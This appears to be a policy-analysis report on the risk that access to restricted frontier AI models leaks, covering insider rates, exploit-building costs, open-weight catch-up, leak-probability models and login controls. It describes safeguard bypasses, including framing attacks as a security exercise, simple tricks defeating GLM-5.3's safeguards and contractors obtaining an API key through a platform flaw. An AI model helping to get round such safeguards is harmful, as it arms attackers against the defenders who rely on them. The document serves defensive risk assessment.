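Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The directive's withdrawal may end the case without a ruling on remote access. The government could then try the same approach again, and developers would still not know whether it was lawful.

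### Does nationality predict insider risk?

Nationality is probably somewhat informative about risk. Chinese law, for example, requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. But security-clearance investigators assess foreign ties by looking at the particular country and relationship, and they ask American citizens the same questions.

The directive instead treated all foreigners alike and did nothing about Americans, which fits the known cases poorly. Ames, Snowden, Teixeira and Schulte were all American. Peter Williams was Australian, so a nationality rule would have excluded him, but it would also have excluded every other citizen of one of America's closest allies. In the Super Micro case, Liaw is American, while Sun and Chang are citizens of Taiwan, which has its own reasons to fear a stronger Chinese military.

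These examples cannot show whether foreigners leak more often. Herbig counted only Americans, and no public study appears to compare leak rates by nationality among people with access to restricted AI models. We can still ask how large the difference would have to be.

The highest long-run rate calculated for known offenders with clearances was 0.8 per million people a year. If foreign nationals spied at ten times that rate, a ban would have to exclude 125,000 of them to prevent one case a year, or 12,500 if the authorities catch only one spy in ten. In a restricted tier of 5,000 people, a fifth of them foreign, the ban would prevent one case every 12 to 125 years. It might still be worthwhile if the expected harm were enormous, but the tier would immediately lose 1,000 users, and the other 4,000 could still leak.

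Nationality is even less likely to predict lesser breaches, such as lending a login to friends. The 26 June exemption suggests that Commerce reached a similar view about at least some foreign employees. It restored their access because they worked for Anthropic or a trusted partner.

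## What does leaked AI access give the person who gets it?

A leaked seat lets its holder use a model until the developer learns of the leak and closes the account, an option Super Micro didn't have with the missing servers. The holder keeps whatever the model has produced by then, and the developer can't recall an exploit that has already been saved. In cybersecurity, a leaked seat currently gives its holder a lead of about half a year over people who rely on open-weight models.

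### Access, outputs and weights

Someone can get a model's outputs without using the model, for example by buying a model-written exploit from an authorized user. Theft of the weights would be the worst loss, because the thief could then run the model privately.

| What leaks | Can the thief copy it? | Can the developer revoke it? | Can the developer log its use? | Can the thief resell it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
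| Use of a hosted model | Only by sharing the account | Yes, by closing the account | Yes | Yes, until the account closes |
| An output, such as an exploit | Yes, freely | No, but a patch may make it useless | Only its creation | Yes, repeatedly |
| The weights | Yes, freely | No | No | Yes, to buyers with suitable hardware |

A thief could share a stolen login with a hundred customers, but they would all lose access when the developer closed the account. An exploit is a file, so each buyer can keep it and resell it.

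*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers who publish a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it, and that anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. Someone who stole a model's weights would be equally free of these controls, though running a model as large as Mythos presumably requires expensive hardware.

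Hosted access can also help someone build a rival model through distillation. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) consider this extremely hard to stop in *Beyond Glasswing*. According to a White House memo in April, such copies do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cyber abilities of GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. But the one distillation network that Anthropic described used more than 20,000 accounts. A single account would yield much less training data, so the exploits someone could produce with it are the greater worry.

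### What remains after the account closes

A thief can collect several exploits before anyone has time to react. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on N-days. These are flaws that a software maker has disclosed and fixed but that remain on devices without the patch. An attacker can find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the patch.

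Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, but not the source code. It found a way to crash the unpatched system for 18 of them, the first in 31 minutes. It then built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of an organisation's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. At the speed of the tests, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices received the patch.

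If Anthropic had closed a stolen account at that moment, the thief would still have had eight exploits and several days when many computers were vulnerable.

If the developer has kept the thief's conversation with the model, it can partly remedy the leak by identifying the flaw the thief found and warning the software's maker. One patch may disable several exploits. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 to attack six successive Firefox releases. Their attacks on the most recent releases relied on an unpublished flaw to get past the browser's defences. They reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

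Such a warning comes only after someone discovers the leak, and the Discord group had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. It also doesn't protect people who don't install updates, which is why criminals could still use Coruna almost three years after Apple fixed the newest browser flaw it exploits.

### The trace left by a large job

Some work uses so much computing that whoever pays for the account should notice. The best example is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving that a message or website is genuine) designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review.

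Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a much faster attack on HAWK. For a small version of the scheme, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the mathematics behind HAWK, and mostly advised the model on managing the project. In the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer wrote that it was particularly concerning that the attack only extends well-known tools.

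The job took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage. Account owners have noticed much smaller thefts, such as one that left a software architect with a $25,000 bill. But a large security firm that regularly spends this much might not notice, especially if the thief is an employee with a plausible project.

Checking a result can take longer than finding it. In a second project, Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The project also cost about $100,000, and the model wrote a billion tokens (short pieces of text). The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. A thief without their expertise would not know whether the result was worth anything. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researchers could run it and see whether it recovered the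 key.

### Would cheaper work stand out?

A weekly spending cap would probably not stop a thief from producing exploits. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, which is one-fiftieth of the cost of the HAWK attack. Under an illustrative cap of $5,000 a week per seat, the HAWK attack would take 20 weeks, but the thief could still produce two Windows exploits every week. Exploits are also easy to check, because they either work or fail.

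These prices don't include preparation. Each successful Firefox attack cost Ament and colleagues about $1,000 in computing, but they spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work altogether, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. Xiao and colleagues likewise gave their models a prepared Windows machine and analysis files. A thief would have to build something similar, but could keep the bill for the stolen seat small by doing much of that work with an open-weight model and using the seat only for the hardest step.

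The remaining safeguards also limit what a thief can do, since even approved users get some refusals. Developers have a commercial reason to reduce those refusals, which annoy legitimate customers. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had just made one of its cyber models, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable.

Skill is probably a stronger limit. An attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Windows exploits help only someone who can already run a program on the victim's computer. In the Firefox tests by Xiao and colleagues, the models attacked only the part of the browser that runs web pages' code. Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator no longer needs specialised expertise to turn patches into exploits, but that is only one stage of an attack. A competent criminal group would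 therefore gain much more from a leaked seat than a curious amateur.

### Why misuse by approved users looks normal

Attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, as the hospital engineer and the extortionist do, so monitoring limits thieves less than it would if their requests differed. For example, when Microsoft publishes its monthly patches, a bank's security team can't install them all at once, so it may ask a model which flaws an attacker could actually exploit.

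The bank has good reason not to rely on Microsoft's ratings. Microsoft rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them. An attacker hoping to strike before the bank installs its patches would ask for the same analysis.

The two differ in who owns the computers on which the exploit will run, and whether that owner has agreed. If a model attacks a live system, the AI developer can see the target's address and could ask for a contract that covers it. Research on widely used software involves no such target, since anyone may download Firefox and look for flaws. If the user later commits a crime with the result, it happens on a computer that the AI developer can't see.

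In their Firefox experiment, Ament and colleagues told GLM-5.3 that their work was a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them, including Z.ai's. They write that, apart from that description, their actions were "indistinguishable from those of a real attacker". The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had said its safeguards were designed to tell harmful activity from authorised testing.

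American developers might have done better, since their safeguards are stricter. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They published this for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. The comparison also matters less for the higher verified tiers, where users are allowed to write exploits and don't need tricks.

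An insider at a testing firm also has real clients, and may use the same exploit for an authorised test and a private sale. If the developer asked which project the work was for, the insider could answer truthfully.

### How long does the lead last?

In June, restricted access gave a clear advantage in building exploits. Mythos Preview built eight exploits from 18 Firefox patches and another eight from the Windows patches. Opus 4.8, the strongest public model in the tests, built two for Firefox and none for Windows, even with its safeguards turned off.

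Open-weight models have been catching up with the best closed models on cyber tasks. Barry's October report for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI had put the gap at four to seven months for two older open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The low end of the four-to-seven-month estimate came from short tasks that each test one skill, and the high end came from long simulated attacks on company networks, for which AISI had fewer tests.

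Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3 as comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to withhold the weights for two weeks, so the gap on this measure was slightly less than five months. Part of the difference from Epoch's figure may come from the choice of dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from October to March or April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

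The measured gap also depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, so this result alone does not show that there is no gap. On 17 general benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private.

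Half a year is therefore a reasonable working estimate, though it may already be out of date. At the end of October, Ament and colleagues wrote that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, were due in early November. Closed models have also improved since Epoch's measurement.

For one restricted model, the lead that remains when a leak begins is roughly

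L − t,

where L is the time open-weight models take to catch up and t is the restricted model's age. If L is six and a half months, someone who gets in on launch day has a lead of six and a half months, and someone who gets in five months later has about six weeks. The Discord group got in on the first day. Developers also add new models to their tiers, and each addition restores the lead of anyone whose leaked seat is still open.

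### Does the short gap make leaks less serious?

Researchers use the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Defenders can use this time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

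Ee and Kraprayoon point out that a buffer delays useful products and makes developers' claims harder to check. It also does little for organisations that cannot use the time. A hospital or water company may have nobody who can use a model to repair its systems, so it may be just as vulnerable when the buffer ends.

One view is that such a short buffer makes leaks fairly unimportant, as Uren (2026) argues in the headline *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Criminals can instead use open-weight models, which are free to download and which no developer can switch off. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task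 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. A thief pays nothing for a stolen seat, but risks losing it or being traced.

The opposite view is that early leaks do the most harm. An attacker with Mythos Preview in early April could have looked for the same Firefox flaws that Mozilla was about to fix. By May Mozilla had fixed many of them, so an attacker who waited for GLM-5.3 would have found fewer. When defenders have only a few months to prepare, a leak in the first weeks removes much of their advantage.

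Both views can be right about different attackers. A criminal exploiting old flaws in neglected computers has little need for leaked access, but an intelligence service after a well-defended target might need it badly and would want it early. Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 trying to attack Chrome with GLM-5.3 and failed, so at least one leading open-weight model still couldn't breach some important targets in October. They did not test whether a restricted model would have succeeded.

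There is also some evidence that wide access does not immediately cause visible disasters. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This is mildly reassuring about leaks too, but a month is a short time, and investigators who find an exploit may be unable to tell which model wrote it.

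### Biology

A leak in biology could give someone dangerous knowledge that no patch can neutralise. Mozilla can send a repair to millions of browsers within days, but even the fastest Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop and test. A six-month buffer could therefore end before defenders had a comparable remedy for a new disease. If a developer discovers that someone misused a biology seat, it can close the account and alert the authorities, but the person will still have the information.

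The bill might reveal less about misuse in scientific work than in cyber work. Someone seeking advice on one step of an experiment may need only a few answers, which cost almost nothing, and an approved scientist may have a good reason to ask the same questions.

The practical barriers are higher, however. A thief needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and can't test the answer by running it on a computer. A wrong answer could waste months. Biology access would therefore be most dangerous with someone who already works in a suitable laboratory, as Bruce Ivins did. Such people are also the most likely to pass the vetting.

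There is less evidence on this question for open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two leading American models on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models.

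A model that doesn't refuse may still give a wrong or useless answer. SaferAI also compared GLM-5.2 only with general models, not with specialised ones such as GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI reserves for vetted organisations. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields, so the half-year estimate does not apply to leaked access to a biology model.

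## How large is the residual risk?

A restricted AI programme with 200 approved organisations and 5,000 seats would probably have between one leak every few years and a couple of leaks a year. The range is wide because several inputs are assumptions, as no developer, evaluator or researcher appears to have published a rate of misuse by approved users. The expected harm is even less certain, because most leaks may cause almost no harm while a single one could cause billions of dollars of damage.

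### From a leak rate to a probability

For each route, the expected number of leaks a year is

λ = n × r × s,

where n is the number of seats or organisations, r is the yearly rate at which each would leak without further controls, and s is the share of those leaks that the controls fail to stop. If controls stop 95 per cent of leaks, s is 0.05.

The expected number of leaks differs from the chance of having one. If λ is 2, some years will have three or four leaks and others will have none. The chance of at least one leak in a year is

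1 − e^(−λ),

where e is about 2.718. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, derives this from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events occur. When the average number of events is λ, the chance of exactly x events is λˣ × e^(−λ) ÷ x!. Setting x to zero leaves e^(−λ), the chance of no leak at all, and subtracting that from one gives the formula.

λ replaces the frequency f in the earlier formula for residual risk, so the expected harm from a route is λ × h.

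### A programme with 5,000 seats

The table uses the earlier rough figures for Project Glasswing, 200 organisations with 25 seats each.

| Route | Yearly rate | Share controls miss | λ | Chance of at least one leak a year | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders, low | 1 per million seats | Already in the rate | 0.005 | 0.5% | Close to known espionage by clearance holders |
| Insiders, high | 1 per 10,000 seats | Already in the rate | 0.5 | 39% | Assumption |
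| Stolen credentials, no extra controls | 1 per 1,000 seats | 100% | 5 | 99% | Assumption |
| Stolen credentials, strong controls | 1 per 1,000 seats | 5% | 0.25 | 22% | Assumption |
| Any leak by an organisation | 1 per 100 organisations | Already in the rate | 2 | 86% | Within the range for attack software |

Only the low insider rate comes from a long record of real cases. The high one is a guess between the rate of espionage and the rate of security violations, which is roughly 800 per million cleared contractors each year. The 1 per cent rate for organisations lies within the range of 0.05 to 2.3 per cent calculated for Shellter and Brute Ratel, but that range depends on guesses about how many customers each had.

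The last row includes leaks of every kind, so adding it to the others would count some leaks twice. Insiders and credential theft under good controls together give a λ of 0.26 to 0.75, or a 23 to 53 per cent chance of at least one leak in a year. The organisation rate gives a much higher figure, which may be too high for AI access because criminals can use a cracked program for years and so have more reason to seek one out than to seek AI access.

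Glasswing's record is too short to show how often partners leak. It had about 50 partners for two months and about 200 for the next six, or roughly 110 organisation-years. Nobody has publicly confirmed a leak by a partner. If 1 per cent of partners leaked each year, there should have been about one leak by now, but there would still be a one-in-three chance of none. Even if every leak becomes public, the record is compatible with any rate up to 2.7 per cent a year, by the same rule that gave the upper limit for pathogen thefts.

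### What 50,000 contractors did

The example leaves out people who work for the developer's suppliers, although the best-documented leak came from them. Anthropic eventually described what is almost certainly the Discord group's access in a risk report in August. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the leak within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it found out through an outside tip, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports.

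According to the same risk report, about 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test models, between May 2025 and April 2026. If all of them had worked there for the full eleven months, one known leak would give a rough rate of about 22 leaks per million person-years. That is 27 to 50 times the rate of known espionage among clearance holders.

Many contractors presumably stayed for less time, which would make the rate higher, but choosing a group because it had a leak exaggerates the rate. A single event is also statistically compatible with rates from about 0.6 to 120 per million, a range that includes both insider rates in the table. For 5,000 seats, the central figure gives a λ of 0.11, or a 10 per cent chance of an insider leak each year.

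The closest thing to a measurement of misuse by trusted people also comes from these contractors. During the same eleven months, a misapplied setting turned off the filters meant to stop the models from helping with biological weapons. The contractors had been vetted by outside vendors, not by Anthropic. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and together they produced about 133 million exchanges.

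After finding the gap, Anthropic had another Claude model search everything people had typed on the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming (deliberate testing of the safeguards). Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either peaceful or harmful purposes.

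Finding no cases among 50,000 people would put the rate of detectable misuse below about 60 per million. But the contractors presumably didn't know that the filters were off, whereas approved users of a restricted tier know what it unlocks. Staff also read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random. This is a weakness because Anthropic acknowledges that a dangerous person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Even if none of the 30 contained real misuse, up to a tenth of the 378, or about 38 transcripts, could have.

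### When one failure causes many leaks

The formula assumes that leaks from different seats are independent. A breach at one contractor can violate this assumption. Suppose a contractor manages the logins for 500 of the 5,000 seats, and thieves break into its systems once in a thousand years on average. The expected number of leaked seats is 0.5 a year, the same as for the high insider rate. But the chance of any leak in a given year is 0.1 per cent instead of 39 per cent, and each breach leaks 500 seats at once.

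If seats are linked in this way, the formula overstates how often leaks happen and understates how bad the worst year could be. The theft from Mercor was partly like this, because a single break-in at a shared supplier could expose several developers.

Controls can also fail together. If two controls each stop 95 per cent of leaks and fail independently, only 0.25 per cent of leaks get past both. But on Anthropic's feedback platforms, one setting disabled both the biology filters and the record of what they would have flagged, so reviewers never saw the traffic the filters should have stopped. The mistake left both protections off for eleven months, and Anthropic concluded that similar undetected faults were now more likely.

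### Which numbers matter most

λ is a product, so doubling any of its three inputs doubles the expected number of leaks. Outsiders can probably guess the number of seats to within a factor of about three, but the possible insider rates span a factor of about 2,000, from 0.4 per million for known espionage to 800 per million for security violations. The average harm is even more uncertain. The Discord group reportedly built simple websites, whereas EternalBlue contributed to about $14 billion of damage.

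Small improvements to strong controls can greatly reduce the residual risk. Raising the share of credential thefts that controls stop from 95 to 99 per cent would cut λ from 0.25 to 0.05, and the yearly chance of a leak from 22 to 5 per cent.

Growth can cancel such gains. In June Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on a more standardised programme to give more vetted users access to Mythos 5. If the programme in the example grew tenfold, to 2,000 organisations and 50,000 seats, every λ would also grow tenfold:

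- At the low insider rate, the yearly chance of at least one leak would rise from 0.5 to 4.9 per cent.
- For stolen credentials with strong controls, it would rise from 22 to 92 per cent.
- At 1 per cent per organisation, it would rise only from 86 to nearly 100 per cent, but the expected number of leaks would go from 2 to 20 a year.

To keep the number of credential thefts steady, the controls would have to stop 99.5 per cent of them.

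This assumes new members are as careful as the old ones. They may well be less careful, since few later applicants will have security teams like those of the first partners. But wider access could also reduce the harm per leak, because more defenders could find and fix flaws first.

### Why the commonest leaks may not do the most harm

In the example, thefts of well-protected credentials are 50 times as frequent as insider leaks, assuming insiders leak at the espionage rate. Insiders would still account for more of the expected harm if the average leak did more than 50 times as much damage as the average theft.

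That is plausible, because someone who buys login data in bulk may not realise that one of the accounts gives access to a restricted model, and may use it so heavily that the owner notices the bill. An insider like Peter Williams knows what the access is worth and can choose the buyer.

Theft of a model's weights by the developer's own staff is presumably rarer than credential theft or resale of access, but would do more lasting damage. According to rud.is, Anthropic's protections for its weights are designed to stop criminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders.

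A long run of harmless leaks would be weak evidence about the average harm. Suppose one leak in 100 causes $10 billion of damage, about as much as NotPetya, and the rest cause none. The average harm is $100 million per leak. At 0.25 leaks a year, the expected harm is $25 million a year, but a disaster would happen only once every 400 years on average. A developer could run such a programme for decades, see no damage and wrongly conclude that leaks didn't matter.

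### Grimes's model of secrets that fail over time

A better-known attempt to calculate how long a large group can keep something to itself comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to test claims such as a faked moon landing. If each of N people has a chance p of exposing the secret in a year, the chance that it has come out after t years is

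L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

A leak by any one person ends the secret. Grimes estimated p from three real scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did. The last column of the table applies his rates to 5,000 seats for one year, using λ = N × p.

| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | p, per million person-years | Chance of a leak from 5,000 seats |
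|---|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 | 2% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 | 2% |
| Flawed forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 | 71% |

Grimes used the lowest rate, about 4 per million, which favours the conspirators. Even so, he calculated that a moon-landing hoax involving NASA's peak workforce of 411,000 would have had a 95 per cent chance of being exposed within 3.7 years. A secret shared by about 2,500 people would have a 5 per cent chance of being exposed within five years.

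His formula gives odd results for very large groups because φ, as a probability, can't exceed 1, while the expected number of leaks can. For the moon landing, N × p is 1.7 leaks a year but φ is only 0.81. Using N × p instead would shorten the 3.7 years to 1.8. With 5,000 people and the lowest rate, the difference is negligible.

Readers noticed another mathematical error within days of publication. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that Grimes had used a formula for a fixed rate even where the group shrank over time, so in some of his curves the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. That March, Grimes (2016) fixed the formula in *Correction*. The error did not affect his results for groups of constant size, including the ones above.

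The estimate of p is a more serious weakness. In the same online discussion, Martin Robbins objected that nobody could derive a general rate from three cases when one value was over 50 times the other two. Richard Tol thought three observations were too few to support any conclusion. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that nobody had produced any estimates before and that Grimes had chosen the lowest of his three.

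Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that Grimes counted only secrets that came out, since nobody can count the others, which would make p too high. But Hagen also criticises him for counting whole workforces, such as all 30,000 NSA employees, when far fewer people knew about the surveillance. Grimes did this deliberately to get a cautious minimum, but it makes p too low. Nobody knows which error is larger. The second error matters more than it might seem for a restricted AI tier, because every seat holder has the access in question, unlike most of the NSA's staff.

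The philosopher M Dentith objected that the people who exposed the three scandals were not conspirators, so their cases don't fit the model. Hagen accepts only part of this objection, because all three people worked within the institutions concerned.

The model also assumes that a person's chance of revealing a secret doesn't change over time. In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes calls the process "memoryless", so someone who has kept a secret for ten years is as likely to reveal it tomorrow as someone who learned it today. Williams had worked at Trenchant or one of its predecessors for about six years before he first contacted a buyer. A constant rate wouldn't account for any buildup of debts or grievances over a career.

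### Exposing a secret and selling access

Even a perfect value of p would measure the public exposure of secrets, while AI developers are worried about covert sales of access. Snowden wanted the public to know what he had found, but a person who sells access wants nobody to know, because the sales can continue only until the developer notices. Somebody therefore has to discover a covert sale, whereas a public leak is visible without any investigation.

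Ten years without a known leak is therefore weaker evidence that a restricted tier is secure than that a conspiracy has stayed secret. A conspiracy becomes public when someone exposes it, but careful sellers can leak access without the developer finding out. If there are λ leaks a year and someone discovers a share d of them, the developer learns of λ × d leaks a year on average. With two leaks a year and a one-in-ten chance of discovering each, it would hear of about one every five years.

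The motives also differ. Someone who would risk prison to expose government wrongdoing may have no interest in selling exploits, and Williams exposed no wrongdoing. Grimes's lowest rate is five to nine times the rate of known espionage among clearance holders, but the two rates measure such different behaviour that neither is evidence for the other.

Access can leak repeatedly, unlike a secret, which can come out only once, so several leaks can be open at the same time. The average number open is λ multiplied by the detection lag in years. With two leaks a year and a lag of two weeks, as with Mythos Preview, the average is 0.08, so the programme has no open leak most of the time. With a lag of 3.3 years, the time it took to identify Williams, the average would be between six and seven. Faster detection could therefore greatly reduce harm even if leaks remained as frequent.

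### What developers have published about misuse

Anthropic's August risk report contains the most detailed public assessment by a developer, but it mostly expresses risk in words. For example, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that these words have strict definitions. Nobody can turn them into a value of λ. According to rud.is, the report has no separate chapter or formal rating for misuse for hacking. This is surprising, because Anthropic restricts a model largely because of its hacking ability.

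Anthropic's February report did not consider the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. After finding the gap in the biology filters, the company raised February's rating from "very low" to "low". An estimate based only on customer seats would also overlook the people who have access through those platforms.

Anthropic gives numbers for one danger, well-resourced groups developing new biological weapons. As thezvi summarises them, each group has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of making an attempt, and each attempt has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success. A successful group has a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade of releasing the weapon, on purpose or by accident.

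Multiplying these figures gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic cites overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups. thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low. The inputs describe laboratories run by hostile groups and don't measure how often an approved scientist would misuse a restricted model.

In its analysis of misaligned AI, Anthropic divides risk into the probability of an event, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. thezvi objects that this is true by definition and helps only if someone can measure the parts. The same objection applies to λ × h, though writing out the parts at least shows which of them are guesses.

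Other publications describe cases without giving a rate. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but a rate can't be calculated without the total number of accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes individual operations, from fake dating apps to systems for monitoring dissidents. Anthropic also says it has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or API key against that customer. It caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests over time, but rud.is reports no count of them.

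Developers could publish the number of seats they close for misuse per seat-year without naming anyone. They know how many seats they have issued, how long each has been open and how many they have closed for misuse. This rate would miss undetected leaks, but it would replace the most uncertain assumptions in the worked example with a measured minimum.

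## Which controls reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

Better login security can stop most people who steal passwords, at modest cost, but it does little to stop an approved user from deliberately sharing access. Limiting what one person can do alone and detecting misuse quickly help more against insiders, but these controls take up honest users' time and reduce their privacy. Only physical security keys have good evidence that they work, and that evidence comes from ordinary company accounts. Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these controls on a restricted AI tier.

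| Control | What it mainly blocks | What it leaves open | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security key | Stolen passwords, fake login pages | Stolen sessions and API keys; willing insiders | Strong, from company accounts |
| Named seats | Casual sharing, anonymous misuse | Users who lend an unlocked computer | Reasoning |
| Short sessions | Sale of old session tokens | Malware still on the computer | Reasoning, some market data |
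| Approved devices and networks | Use of stolen logins from elsewhere | Intruders already inside the network; insiders | Reasoning |
| Prompt removal of leavers | Old accounts and forgotten keys | Current staff | Individual cases |
| Proof of permission to test | Attacks on other people's live systems | Research on software anyone can download | Reasoning |
| Usage caps | Resale to many customers, bulk copying of answers | A few valuable exploits | Costs measured in model tests |
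| Monitoring across accounts | Misuse spread over many requests | Misuse that resembles normal work | Developers' descriptions of cases |
| Two-person approval | One person acting alone | Two people who cooperate; careless approvals | Reasoning |

### What a security key can and can't do

A physical security key stores a secret number that never leaves the device. At each login, the website sends a new challenge, the key signs it with the secret number, and the website checks the signature. A stolen password therefore isn't enough to log in. The key responds only to the site where the user registered it, so a fake login page can't get a valid signature.

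Google reported in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. A year later, researchers working with Google found that codes sent by text message stopped 76 per cent of targeted attacks, while security keys stopped all of them.

According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, the company accepts only certified keys whose secret number nobody can copy, and the key must provide proof of its model when the user registers it. A passkey (a login credential that replaces a password) doesn't qualify if the user keeps it on a phone or in a password manager.

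As Biometric Update explains, the identity check connects a real person to the account, and the key protects that account at later logins. Neither shows whose requests the account sends after login. An approved user can log in and then give a friend remote control of the computer, or type in the friend's requests.

### How thieves get around the key

Physical security keys protected the internet security company Cloudflare against stolen passwords, but not against a stolen session token. In July 2022, attackers sent at least 76 of its employees text messages that led to a fake login page. Three employees entered their passwords, but the attackers couldn't log in without the keys. In October 2023, other attackers got into part of Cloudflare's systems with a session token stolen from Okta, its login supplier. The token belonged to someone who had already logged in, so the attackers didn't need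 a key.

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes how the company tries to limit this risk by shortening sessions, alerting users to new logins and letting them review the devices on which they are logged in. OpenAI doesn't give the new session length, which matters because a token that malware copies at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left. That would be 15 days for a 30-day session and six hours for a 12-hour one.

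Short sessions should make stolen logins sold in bulk less useful, because tokens may change hands several times before anyone uses them. Even now, only 29 per cent of the Anthropic tokens in Okta's sample had not expired. But a thief whose malware is still on the victim's computer can copy the next token.

A company can also accept requests only from approved devices or internet addresses. By default, OpenAI requires a list of approved addresses from API customers using GPT-6 Cyber. This stops a thief in another country from using a copied key directly, but the thief might still send requests through an infected computer on the approved network.

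API keys are a problem because software has to use them without a person present. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that OpenAI can't have both full automation and a hardware check on every request. Requiring someone to touch a hardware key for each request would stop an overnight scan until morning, but requests that skip this check rely on a credential that a thief can steal.

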